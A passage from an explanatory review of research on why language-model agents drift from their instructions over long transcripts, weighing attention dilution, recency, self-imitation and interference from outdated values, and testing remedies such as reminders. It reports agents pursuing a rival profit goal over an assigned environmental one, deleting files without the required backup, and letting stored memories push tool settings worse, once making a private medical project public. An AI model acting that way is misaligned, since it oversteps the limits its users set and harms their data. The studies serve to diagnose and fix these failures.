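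The random strings are also a strange substitute. An agent that copied them couldn't call its tools, so it invested nothing and received the maximum drift score. This shows that the models copy their own past replies, even useless ones. It doesn't show that they take up a rival goal and buy oil stocks, which is a different problem from ceasing to work.

The statistical support is also weak. For the three models that drifted, the team checked whether scores with random strings correlated with scores after a real profit phase. The six correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, compared with −0.48 to 0.77 for the repeated token. Each is based on five phase lengths, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the twelve correlations does. Any two scores that grow with phase length will also correlate to some degree. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only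 suggestive.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception. It failed to sell old stocks almost as much after the repeated token as after a real profit phase, so distance may have been enough to cause this kind of failure in this model. The tests with filler and random strings also stopped at 32 quarters because of their cost. These models are also old, and most of the newer ones that Menon and colleagues tested resisted simple goal switching.

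### Filler in newer experiments

Length alone can lower accuracy, at least in weaker models. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Du and colleagues in which irrelevant material or mere spacing lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by 14% to 85%, although the models could still repeat all the evidence they needed. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when their history contained no errors. It is still unclear how much of the loss of obedience is due to length.

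*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of length and content separately in ordinary conversations. A simulated user revealed a task piece by piece over several turns. The researchers replayed the same user messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On 264 conversations with five models, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word until it matched the length of the original reply, the gain was 0.068.

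The models did better without their own earlier replies, and they kept almost all of that gain when the length was restored. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still have a small effect in either direction. The team also replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. The benefit of replacing a reply was unrelated to its distance from the end of the conversation (a correlation of −0.005).

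This test measured how well the models did a task, not whether they kept a rule. The conversations were short, with about six earlier replies each in the one-at-a-time test. The models' history also sometimes helped. Across the full set of 2,973 conversations, replacing it lowered scores on coding tasks by 0.133, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful work, and lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by 0.149.

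Real agent transcripts gave a similar result. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared snapshots of long coding sessions donated by developers with meaningless Latin-style filler of the same length and turn structure. The researchers asked each model questions such as which programming language it liked best. After a real session, 17 of 23 models moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3, for example by naming a favourite instead of saying they had no preferences. The shift was often present at the earliest snapshot and didn't grow steadily afterwards, whereas dilution predicts a gradual change.

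Ding and colleagues also ended some of the transcripts with a simple format rule telling the model to output one shell command, with no introduction or formatting marks. In chats without tools, models broke the rule more often after a real session than after filler. The rule was the newest text in the transcript, so distance can't explain the difference. Simple imitation doesn't fully explain it either. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects changed the models' manner about as much as the original did, so the models weren't continuing one particular history. They may have been reacting to coding work in general.

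### Eight rules in one file

Yeran Gamage's *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* is closer to the office assistant's problem, because it tracks how well models follow explicit rules over many turns. It covers 12 models from eight providers in 4,416 trials. In each trial, a model investigates a simulated server fault. At turn 2 it reads a policy file containing eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. The user asks a few specific questions and then keeps telling the model to continue. The trial ends at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user asks for a detailed written summary of the incident and a program checks it against all eight rules.

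Gamage ran three versions of the experiment. The plain version used three tools. Another added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. The padding version added descriptions of 20 monitoring tools that had the same structure but were unrelated to cloud operations or security.

The best-known result is that Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, while it included the required incident number every time. Rule-by-rule data exist for four models. In the plain version, compliance changed as follows between turn 5 and turn 25:

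| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
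| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The abstract reports that Mistral's "omission compliance" fell from 73% to 33% by turn 16, but those figures cover only the rule against bullet points. Averaged over all five prohibitions, Mistral's compliance fell from 95% at turn 5 to 80% at turn 16 and 71% at turn 25. Bullet points and code blocks account for 86% of its total loss, and bullet points alone account for 78% of Qwen's. Nemotron's compliance with the bullet-point rule varied between 43% and 77% with no clear trend, and it followed the requirements more reliably as the conversation went on. Gemma broke no rules in this version.

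A more cautious summary is that two models used more and more bulleted lists. The final request encourages lists because it asks for a long, detailed technical document. The effect of the other prohibitions is also unclear. Every version of the experiment includes the policy file, so we can't tell how often a model would have avoided the word "however" without being told to.

Nor do prohibitions always fare worse than requirements. When Kruthof sorted the constraints on research proposals into eight types, models departed from prohibitions least often, in 2.5% of checks, and from limits on resources most often, in 19.8%. (A language model assigned the types.)

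For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a summary broke at least one rule. In the plain version, the share of summaries that did rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 in Llama 3.3 70B, and from 23% to 70% in Claude 3 Haiku. In GPT-4.1 it fell from 10% to 3%. GPT-4o mini broke a rule in every trial at every depth, so this measure could not show any decline with depth.

The trials may also not be fully independent of each other. In the plain version, all 30 trials of a cell used the same script and simulated tools, and Gamage set the models' randomness to zero.

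Still, position alone does not easily explain the table. All eight rules were in one short file that the model read at turn 2, so they had the same position and the same authority, yet the model kept following some and largely stopped following others. Dilution could explain this if all eight rules lost influence equally and only the rule against bullet points faced a habit strong enough to overcome its remaining influence, but then the habit would matter as much as the dilution.

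### Extra tools and padding

Gamage attributes the decay to attention dilution. If that is right, 10,000 extra tokens should lower compliance at any depth. In Mistral, the cloud tools lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5. From turn 10 on they made little difference, and at turns 16 and 20 compliance was slightly higher with them. Qwen's results fit dilution better. At turn 5, it followed the rule in 10% of trials with the extra tools and 60% without them.

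The padding version should show whether the length of the tool descriptions or their content caused the extra violations. Gamage ran it only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, neither of which is among the four models in the table. The cloud tools had raised the share of summaries with a violation by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Gemini and 7.3 in Llama. The padding descriptions were nearly 30% longer than the cloud tool descriptions, but they reproduced only 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama.

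For those two models, the content of the added text mattered more than its length. Gamage also reports that the number of tokens predicted failure across the whole data set, while the number of turns did not. But the cloud tools add length and distracting content together, so this correlation can't separate their effects.

The placement of the tools also complicates the comparison, because software commonly puts tool descriptions near the start of the prompt, above the conversation. If that happened here, the extra tools lengthened the transcript without moving the policy file further from the final request, so the comparison would test dilution but not distance.

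### Whether visible compliance sustains itself

Gamage's main open question is a rival explanation that the imitation account suggests. An agent may keep following a visible requirement such as "STATUS:" because its earlier outputs give it examples to copy, while obeying a prohibition leaves none.

Nemotron's compliance rose from 57% to 100% on one requirement and from 37% to 100% on another. Self-reinforcement would produce roughly this pattern, while dilution alone would produce a fall. Gamage prefers dilution partly because self-reinforcement should make compliance reliable from turn 5, and in Nemotron it wasn't. But self-reinforcement takes time to develop, because it depends on the model's own earlier examples.

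Self-reinforcement can explain why obedience to the prohibitions declines with depth if violations reinforce themselves too. Gamage also argues that it can't, but a bulleted list is just as visible as "STATUS:", and once a model has written one, it has an example of breaking the rule to copy in every later reply. Gamage concedes under the study's limitations that such copying may have inflated the failure rates.

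Self-reinforcement doesn't easily explain the results for the audit tag. Qwen added the tag to between 23% and 47% of its summaries, with no upward trend. Gamage suggests that the tag differs from the other requirements because it leaves no visible trace, but a model that follows the rule visibly ends every reply with the tag. Perhaps Qwen omitted the tag so often at the beginning that the omissions reinforced themselves. But Nemotron started from similar levels and improved, and an explanation that can fit both results after the fact doesn't predict much.

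A much larger experiment on a single visible requirement raises the same doubt. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions. In all but the control runs, an instruction file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so its presence is good evidence that the agent was following the rule.

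The odds that the agent included the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each function it wrote, whereas they should have risen if visible compliance sustained itself. When the task was to build an analytics dashboard, compliance in one category of files, interface components, was 98% for the first three functions, 66% for the next twelve and 14% after that. Compliance did not decline overall in another task, adding a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, and much of the average decline came within the first three or four functions, too early for a long transcript to be the cause.

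McMillan set out to study position and found no detectable difference in compliance when the rule moved from line 2 to line 250 of a 250-line file. Compliance was between 62% and 68% at all five positions tested. The file is short compared with an agent's whole transcript, and the experiment can't rule out effects smaller than about six points. Compliance varied far more with the task, at 71% when the agent built the dashboard and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar.

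### Stating a rule and following it

If distance made a rule inaccessible to the model, the model should also have trouble stating it. Arike and colleagues tested something close to this by asking the agent, at the end of each goal-switching run, to state the goal it was generally following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the answers, which mostly agreed with the agents' behaviour. When Sonnet was the agent, it never named a wrong goal, even after transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs under pressure.

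The question put to GPT-4o mini was about the goal the agent was following, not the one it had been given. An agent that has been buying oil stocks and says it aims for high returns may be describing itself accurately, so such an answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model had forgotten its instructions.

In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku could still retrieve an instruction it was not following. After 64 quarters of pursuing profits, it recounted both phases of its instructions in detail, including the order to focus exclusively on environmental impact, and then said it was now choosing stocks purely for growth. The question itself seemed to help GPT-4o in one run, where the model restated its goal and then named two high-emission stocks it ought to sell.

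Newer tests ask the model to state the rule. In those by Zhu and Yuan and by Kruthof, models could usually state a rule they had broken. Kruthof points out that the brief was still in the context, so the test measures whether the model can find and reproduce the rule on request, not whether it remembers it. Gemini 3.1 Pro at first seemed to recall only 81% of its constraints, but a length limit had cut off many of its answers. With a higher limit, it passed the test in every run under pressure.

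The finding that models can state the rules they violate has a clear counterexample among small models. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B in conversations where the user's constraints changed. The model followed 88.7% of the active constraints at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. When a system prompt told it to write down the current constraints before each answer, its list matched the correct one only 0.3% of the time, and it followed the constraints less well than it had without the prompt. It left out rules, invented others from the content of the task, and never recorded that the user had withdrawn one. An exact match is a harsh standard, since one omission makes the whole list count as wrong. But this model evidently couldn't keep track of its rules, so the finding may hold only for larger models and for rules that stay the same.

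We can't tell from Gamage's experiment which kind of failure occurred in Mistral. Gamage calls the pattern "Security-Recall Divergence", but "recall" there means compliance with the three requirements. After the summary, the user asked only about the times in the server log, and nobody asked Mistral at turn 25 whether it was allowed to use bullet points.

### An experiment that could decide

Gamage suggests, as future work, testing models late in a conversation with an artificially perfect history. The bullet-point rule makes this fairly easy. A program could take Mistral's transcripts just before the summary at turn 25 and turn every bulleted list in the earlier replies into a numbered list, which the policy allows. The length and the position of the rule would stay almost the same. Mistral would then write the summary again. If compliance rises from 20% to 73% or more, the model had been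 copying its own violations. If it stays near 20%, imitation isn't the cause.

Two more changes would separate the two versions of the position account. The experimenter could add text above the policy file, which makes the transcript longer but leaves the rule at the same distance from the summary. Or the model could read the file at turn 24 instead of turn 2, in a transcript of the same total length. In their pure forms, the explanations predict the following for the bullet-point rule:

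| Change to the transcript | Attention dilution | Preference for recent text | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn past bulleted lists into numbered ones | No change | No change | Compliance rises |
| Add 30,000 tokens above the policy file | Compliance falls | No change | No change |
| Move the policy file to turn 24 | No change | Compliance rises | No change |

The changes also need to be tested in combination, because a clean history might matter only when the rule is far away. If the priority account is right, none of these changes will help much, and the same request will produce the same violations at turn 5. Deletion can't cause violations unless the harness compacts the transcript.

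For mathematics problems, *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses three kinds of filler at lengths of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens: similar problems with worked solutions, the same problems without solutions, and unrelated prose. For the incident summary, the added text should follow this scheme rather than repeat a token. The equivalents would be other incident reports with bulleted lists, the same reports in plain paragraphs, and ordinary prose.

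The test should compare obedience at one fixed step, because errors add up over a longer run even if no single step gets harder (*Benchmarking the Residual*, 2026). After that step, the experimenter should copy the transcript and ask the agent there to state the rule, as Kruthof did.

Gamage's 30 trials per cell would be enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 55%. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 35% would take around 140 trials per cell, and the models' outputs would need some randomness so that the trials aren't near-copies of each other.

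The office assistant is harder to test this way, because changing its past behaviour also changes what other people did. A transcript in which it asked before each of thirty deletions has to include thirty replies from Mara, and those replies are evidence that she wants it to ask. The experimenter could also add thirty messages to the version in which the assistant didn't ask, with Mara thanking it for files it has already deleted. But then the assistant might reasonably conclude that it no longer needs to ask.

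## When old instructions count for too much

A rule that the user has withdrawn usually has advantages besides coming first, so primacy may not be the reason an agent keeps obeying it. By step 200, the office assistant's transcript contains Mara's ban on writing to Halden, perhaps thirty notes about skipping Halden's letters, and a single message lifting the ban. The assistant could still be following the ban because it came early, because the transcript repeats it more often than the message lifting it, or because nothing marks it as expired.

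A model's mistakes can help separate these explanations. If early position is the cause, the model should revert most often to the oldest of several outdated versions. If repetition is the cause, errors should increase with the number of outdated versions, even when the text stays the same length. If the model can't tell which version is current, clearly labeling it should reduce errors. Early position can't explain some cases, such as the goal-reversal test, where the old goal was no longer in the system prompt.

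### Proactive interference

In psychology, proactive interference occurs when older learning disrupts the recall of something newer. In a typical experiment, people learn to pair a cue with one word, then with another, and must recall the second word. The reverse, in which new learning disrupts recall of the old, is called retroactive interference.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted this experiment for language models. The model reads a stream of entries, such as "visual art: Pollock" or "tools: plunger", and must then give the latest value for each category. The main experiment had 46 categories, each with 3 to 400 values, in shuffled order. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of values per category, so going from 10 to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. With one exception, mid-sized models fell from perfect accuracy to zero, while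 the largest models still did fairly well at 400 values per category. People's accuracy levels off in comparable tasks, according to research that Wang and Sun cite.

To test whether length was the cause, they kept the stream the same length and changed how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories and scored below 5% with all 46, so length alone doesn't explain the failure. But the test varied only how many answers the model had to give. Each category had just as many old values competing with the current one in both cases.

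In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied how many times a variable's value changed, using unrelated lines to keep the total length constant. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the value never changed, and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters tolerated more changes. They answered every prompt correctly when the value never changed, but made errors at the same length with 64 old values. This is good evidence that the number of old values reduces accuracy independently of length.

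A simplified version of their explanation applies the dilution formula to *k* old values that compete with the current one. If the model copies values in proportion to the attention they receive, and the current value has an advantage of *a*, the probability that the model copies it is

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-a}}$$

| Old values | With an advantage of 2 | With an advantage of 5 |
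|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 48% | 95% |
| 30 | 20% | 83% |

Whatever their order, thirty weak old values, such as the office assistant's notes about Halden, can together outweigh a current value that is much stronger than any one of them. *Learning to Forget* (2026) makes the same argument about the number of old values.

The models still held the current value internally. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read it from the model's internal state. When Qwen answered with an old value, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting attention from the old values to the current one raised accuracy from 42% to 89%. However, only Qwen gave old values clearly more attention in its wrong answers than in its right ones. In Llama, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

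### Which old value comes back

In tests by Guo and colleagues, Qwen's errors favored later old values, whereas primacy predicts that the first value should return most often. When there were two old values, all 54 of Qwen's old-value errors returned the later one. With eight, 44% returned the latest old value, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, and none returned the first. Wang and Sun also found that when there were few updates, the models' wrong answers came from just before the correct value. The models returned much older values, including many from the very beginning, only as accuracy collapsed.

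Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, make the strongest case for primacy. They gave 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. When they combined the results from all difficulty levels, every model did better on first values, although Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly balanced. People in such experiments, by contrast, usually forget the old pairing more than the new one.

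But the first values were also easier to find. The stream opened with one entry for each of the 46 categories, so all the first values were together, while the latest values were scattered among other updates. When each category had only three values, wrong answers to questions about the latest value tended to come from early entries. With more values per category, the average position of these wrong answers moved to the middle of the stream, where random picking would put it. The experiment shows that models handle questions about first and latest values differently, but it is weaker evidence that an early position gives a value more influence.

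A model can also use an outdated value because it was mentioned recently. When Guo and colleagues had a user mention an outdated preference again near the end of a conversation, Qwen answered with it in 75.5 to 94.5% of cases, compared with 16% without the repeated mention. Some of those repetitions could be read as a change of mind. When the user explicitly called the preference outdated, the rate fell to 25.5%. In a separate comparison, moving such a labelled mention closer to the question raised Qwen's error rate from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o made no such errors at either distance. The office assistant's latest note about skipping a Halden letter could similarly lead it to follow the ban again.

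General instructions to forget have a limited effect. Wang and Sun inserted a sentence telling the model to forget all previous updates to a category. At 100 updates per category, accuracy improved by less than ten percentage points, and errors clustered just before the inserted sentence. It worked better to insert a made-up exchange in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. But only two or three updates per category came after the exchange, so the model was still far from ignoring the earlier ones.

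A single replacement instruction in an ordinary conversation seems easier to follow. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that in the SEQUOR conversations of Canaverde and colleagues, compliance returned to its starting level when the user replaced a constraint, then declined faster than before. If the old constraint had dominated because it came first, compliance with the new one should have started lower.

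The simplest form of the problem has largely disappeared in stronger models. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an outdated one in 32 of 36 prompts even when it reasoned briefly first, but GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still fail on more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though a length limit cut off nine of Opus's responses. Both got all 40 right when they could read the final state directly. With only the log, they had to work out that state by following the moves, so a wrong answer may be a tracking error rather than an old value outweighing a new one.

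In another version, some moves took effect only if a later line confirmed them. Opus got 12 of 17 right, compared with 16 of 17 when the log recorded each effect where it happened. The difference may mean that Opus has trouble working out what is current, but with 17 cases it could be chance.

### Early guesses

The outdated item can also be the model's own assumption. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later says that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 conversations.

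When the instruction was split across several turns, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received it all at once. Giving the model all the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so splitting the instruction had removed little information. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. In the multi-turn version, the best and worst runs of the same task differed by about 50 points.

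Models often answered before they had the necessary information, then built on that answer. In the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so part of this gap could reflect differences between the tasks. Even correct programs were 27% longer after a multi-turn conversation than after a complete instruction, which is consistent with models adding to their first attempts when they should start again.

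Primacy explains little of this. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, even though everything in such a short conversation is near the end. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged", the benefit didn't depend on how far back the reply was. Laban and colleagues did find a position effect in their summarising task, where by the eighth turn models cited documents from the first and last turns more often than those in between. But that effect favours both ends of the conversation, and it concerns the user's documents, not the model's guesses.

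The problem with the early guess looks more like a failure to mark it as provisional. The simulated user supplied the next detail without saying that the previous answer was wrong, so the transcript contained an answer that looked finished and that nobody had withdrawn. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also blame a gap between what the user means and what the model assumes rather than a lack of ability. The imitation account fits too, because the model is continuing its own earlier work.

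Laban and colleagues tested models no newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so their figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in late 2026. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) concludes from several later studies that models may rely too heavily on their own incorrect turns, and looks for ways to locate the turn that caused the problem.

### Early rules in a long list

Long lists of rules test primacy more fairly, because every rule can be of the same kind, appear once and remain in force. Kutomanov describes IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, each a separate instruction. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the rate for the first third.

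With few instructions, models broke early and late ones about equally often. The gap was largest at 150 to 200 instructions, where models broke late instructions noticeably more often than early ones. With more instructions than that, the errors were again spread evenly over the list. The best of the 20 models followed only 68% of 500 instructions.

This is the clearest position effect among the cases in this section, since the early instructions had no advantage in number, authority or relevance. But it may come from the order in which the model carries out the instructions, rather than from how well it reads the early ones. A model that works through the list from the top could finish its report before it reaches the end of the list. The small models trained on free recall likewise began their output with the first words.

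The direction of the bias also varies between models. In an older experiment that Kutomanov summarises, models had to write a text using between 3 and 20 given words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 used the early words more often, while the 7-billion version of Llama 2 and the 8-billion version of Llama 3 used the late ones more often. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between position and compliance in lists of up to ten instructions, which agrees with the IFScale result for short lists.

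Models still struggled with long lists of rules in 2026. Kutomanov reports that in the experiment from *Prompt Design at Scale*, almost no answer from any of the five models followed every rule once there were 80. That shows a limit on the number of rules, but not whether the models followed the early ones more reliably. Order might matter for the office assistant if its system prompt contained 150 rules, but it is unlikely to explain why the assistant follows one of Mara's two messages about Halden over the other.

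### Preferences that spread to other tasks

Some agents store facts about a user, including preferences, and add them to later prompts. A stored preference may still be true but irrelevant to the task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether such preferences change the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool. In one of their 105 scenarios, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The scenario tests whether the user's reading preference leads the agent to choose a quick check of the data when a thorough one is appropriate.

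The scenarios covered five traits, such as impatience and thrift, and seven professional fields. For each one, Dabas and colleagues compared the agent's settings without memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that expressed the trait. They then measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse:

$$r = \frac{\text{important settings that became worse than without memories}}{\text{all important settings}}$$

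Across eight models, this rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones. The two sets matched in length and format and appeared in the same place in the prompt, so position can't explain the difference. A small share of biased memories produced nearly the full effect, so it doesn't take many repetitions.

These rates are much higher than one should expect in ordinary use, because a language model rewrote each scenario up to four times to maximize drift in GPT-5.2 and could see the tool's settings while writing the memories. When the team swapped memories between scenarios with the same trait, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. Much of the original effect in GPT-5.4 therefore depended on memories tailored to the task.

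Real tools have similar weak points, though. A scanner flagged 608 of 6,062 tools in a public registry. The team built scenarios for 50 flagged tools and produced drift in 42, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools. In one test, the agent changed a medical code project from private to public.

This seems to happen because models don't limit a preference to the situations where it applies. In Llama-3.3-70B, the biased memories moved the model's internal state in the same direction as an explicit order to act on the trait. Pushing the state back restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. Shared words also contributed, since replacing them with synonyms reduced the excess rate over neutral memories from 0.33 to 0.24.

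Models applied memories too widely even when Dabas and colleagues put them directly into the prompt with their personal context stated. Three common memory systems made the task harder because they often removed that context and stored the preference as a general directive. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate only from 0.50 to 0.33. A separate filter removed every biased memory from these scenarios, but in 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

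Suppose the office assistant has stored a remark that Mara throws out clothes she hasn't worn for a year. If the remark becomes "Mara prefers to discard unused things," the assistant could think she wants forty old renderings deleted.

### How summaries can strengthen a preference

Repeated summarising could turn a weak preference into a strong one. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary records that the user likes spicy food, and a later one records that the user loves very spicy food. Eventually the agent recommends wings with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli.

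One argument is that if each rewrite can introduce an error of up to ε, the total after *T* rewrites can grow to *T*ε. Checking the memory against the original record every *N* rewrites would limit the total to about *N*ε. These are upper limits, not measurements of the actual error. Errors in different rewrites might cancel out, and losing detail doesn't by itself make a preference stronger.

The first step in the example is easy to believe, because a shorter summary is likely to drop a qualifier such as "mildly", which makes the preference sound stronger. The memory systems that Dabas and colleagues tested provide some evidence for this kind of change, since they dropped the context that limited a preference. The second step, however, requires the model to add intensity that wasn't there.

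If a summary of Mara's ban on writing to Halden leaves out "until I have spoken to them", the ban appears permanent. When she later says she has spoken to them, the agent may not realize that this lifts the ban, especially if the summary has also dropped her explicit permission to answer.

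## What the remedies show

A developer can try to keep an agent to its rules without knowing why it breaks them. The harness can repeat a rule, raise the model's attention to it, clean up the transcript or block the forbidden action. Trying these remedies also tests the four accounts, because they differ on which remedies should work. But most remedies change several things at once, so a success often fits more than one account.

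### Where to put an instruction

In advice for Claude 2, Anthropic told developers to put instructions at the end of a long prompt, where the model would recall them best. A later Anthropic guide added that putting the question at the end could improve answers by up to 30% in tests. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models, still recommends placing documents of 20,000 tokens or more above the question and instructions, but no longer gives a figure for the improvement.

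The advice is consistent with a bias toward recent text, but it applies to a single prompt containing documents. An agent's transcript grows at every step, so an instruction placed at the end doesn't stay there. In McMillan's test, which is the closest to an agent's situation, moving a rule within a 250-line instruction file made no detectable difference.

Putting the rule at both the start and the end avoids having to choose between them, but repetition has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* tells developers to state each instruction once. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut token use by 41 to 66%. Those prompts also had fewer examples and simpler tool descriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from removing repetition. OpenAI also warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" can make the model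 request approval for safe actions that the user already expects.

That side effect suggests that extra copies strengthen an instruction. Under the dilution formula, adding a second copy of the 50-token instruction among 100,000 other tokens would raise the instruction's share of attention from 7% to 13%, regardless of the copy's position. But a model could also infer from the repetition that the developer cares a lot about approval, which is closer to the priority account. Either way, these models seem to overreact to a repeated rule more often than developers might expect if the models' main problem were forgetting.

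According to Willison's notes from a talk with the Claude Code team, Anthropic also recently cut the product's system prompt by 80%, and long lists of things not to do can make the latest models' work worse.

### Reminders during a task

Re-injection means repeating a rule near the current step in the transcript. Anthropic recommends reminders in the user's turn for very long conversations, although its *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says the need for them was more of a problem with earlier models. Gamage proposes repeating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3.

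If the office assistant's harness repeated all 2,000 tokens of its system prompt and tool descriptions every five steps, it would add 80,000 tokens by step 200, making the transcript 50% longer. The coding agent OPENDEV, described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), instead sends a short reminder just before the decision it concerns, such as a reminder to run the tests after the agent has edited code. This adds far fewer tokens, but the harness has to detect the decision in time.

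A reminder makes a rule more recent, adds another copy of it, and restores it if compaction has deleted it. It may also raise the rule's priority by showing that somebody still cares about it. When a reminder works, its success therefore doesn't show which of these effects was responsible.

Some designs at least limit the repetition. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a system message that the harness resends after every round of tool results, while Anthropic's servers hide the earlier copies from the model. At each turn of a planning experiment, *AdaPlanBench* (2026) gives the agent a list of all the constraints disclosed so far and keeps only the latest list.

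*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what restating a rule does when nothing has been deleted from the transcript. In one of its 103 scenarios, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but back it up first. About 6,000 tokens of harmless chat follow, about topics such as Japanese writing and Bauhaus architecture. The user then asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file, and either repeats the backup condition or leaves it out. A program checks the agent's tool calls and the final state of the files.

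The table shows how often each model completed the task but broke the rule, averaged over five runs of every scenario:

| Model | Short history, rule not restated | Long history, rule not restated | Long history, rule restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
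| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 31.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 25.0% | 17.5% |

A few thousand tokens of unrelated text were enough to make GPT-5.5 break the rule in one run out of eight. The rule was still in the transcript, so its removal can't explain the violations. The chat contained no earlier deletions for the agent to copy, and the task was equally tempting after a short history and a long one. This makes the result better evidence for the position account than most of the controlled comparisons.

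The model may instead have misjudged whether the rule still applied. The renewed request mentions the deletion but not the backup. After dozens of messages about other things, a model might take it as a complete new instruction, whereas after a short history it is more obviously a continuation. If this reading is right, a change of subject might matter more than the amount of text.

Shen and colleagues also compared remedies on Qwen3.5-4B, the model with the most violations after a long history:

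| Added to the renewed request | Completed the task but broke the rule | Completed the task safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.1% | 47.0% |
| A general reminder | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| Three passages from the history, found by keyword search | 16.5% | 57.5% |
| The specific rule | 4.3% | 76.3% |

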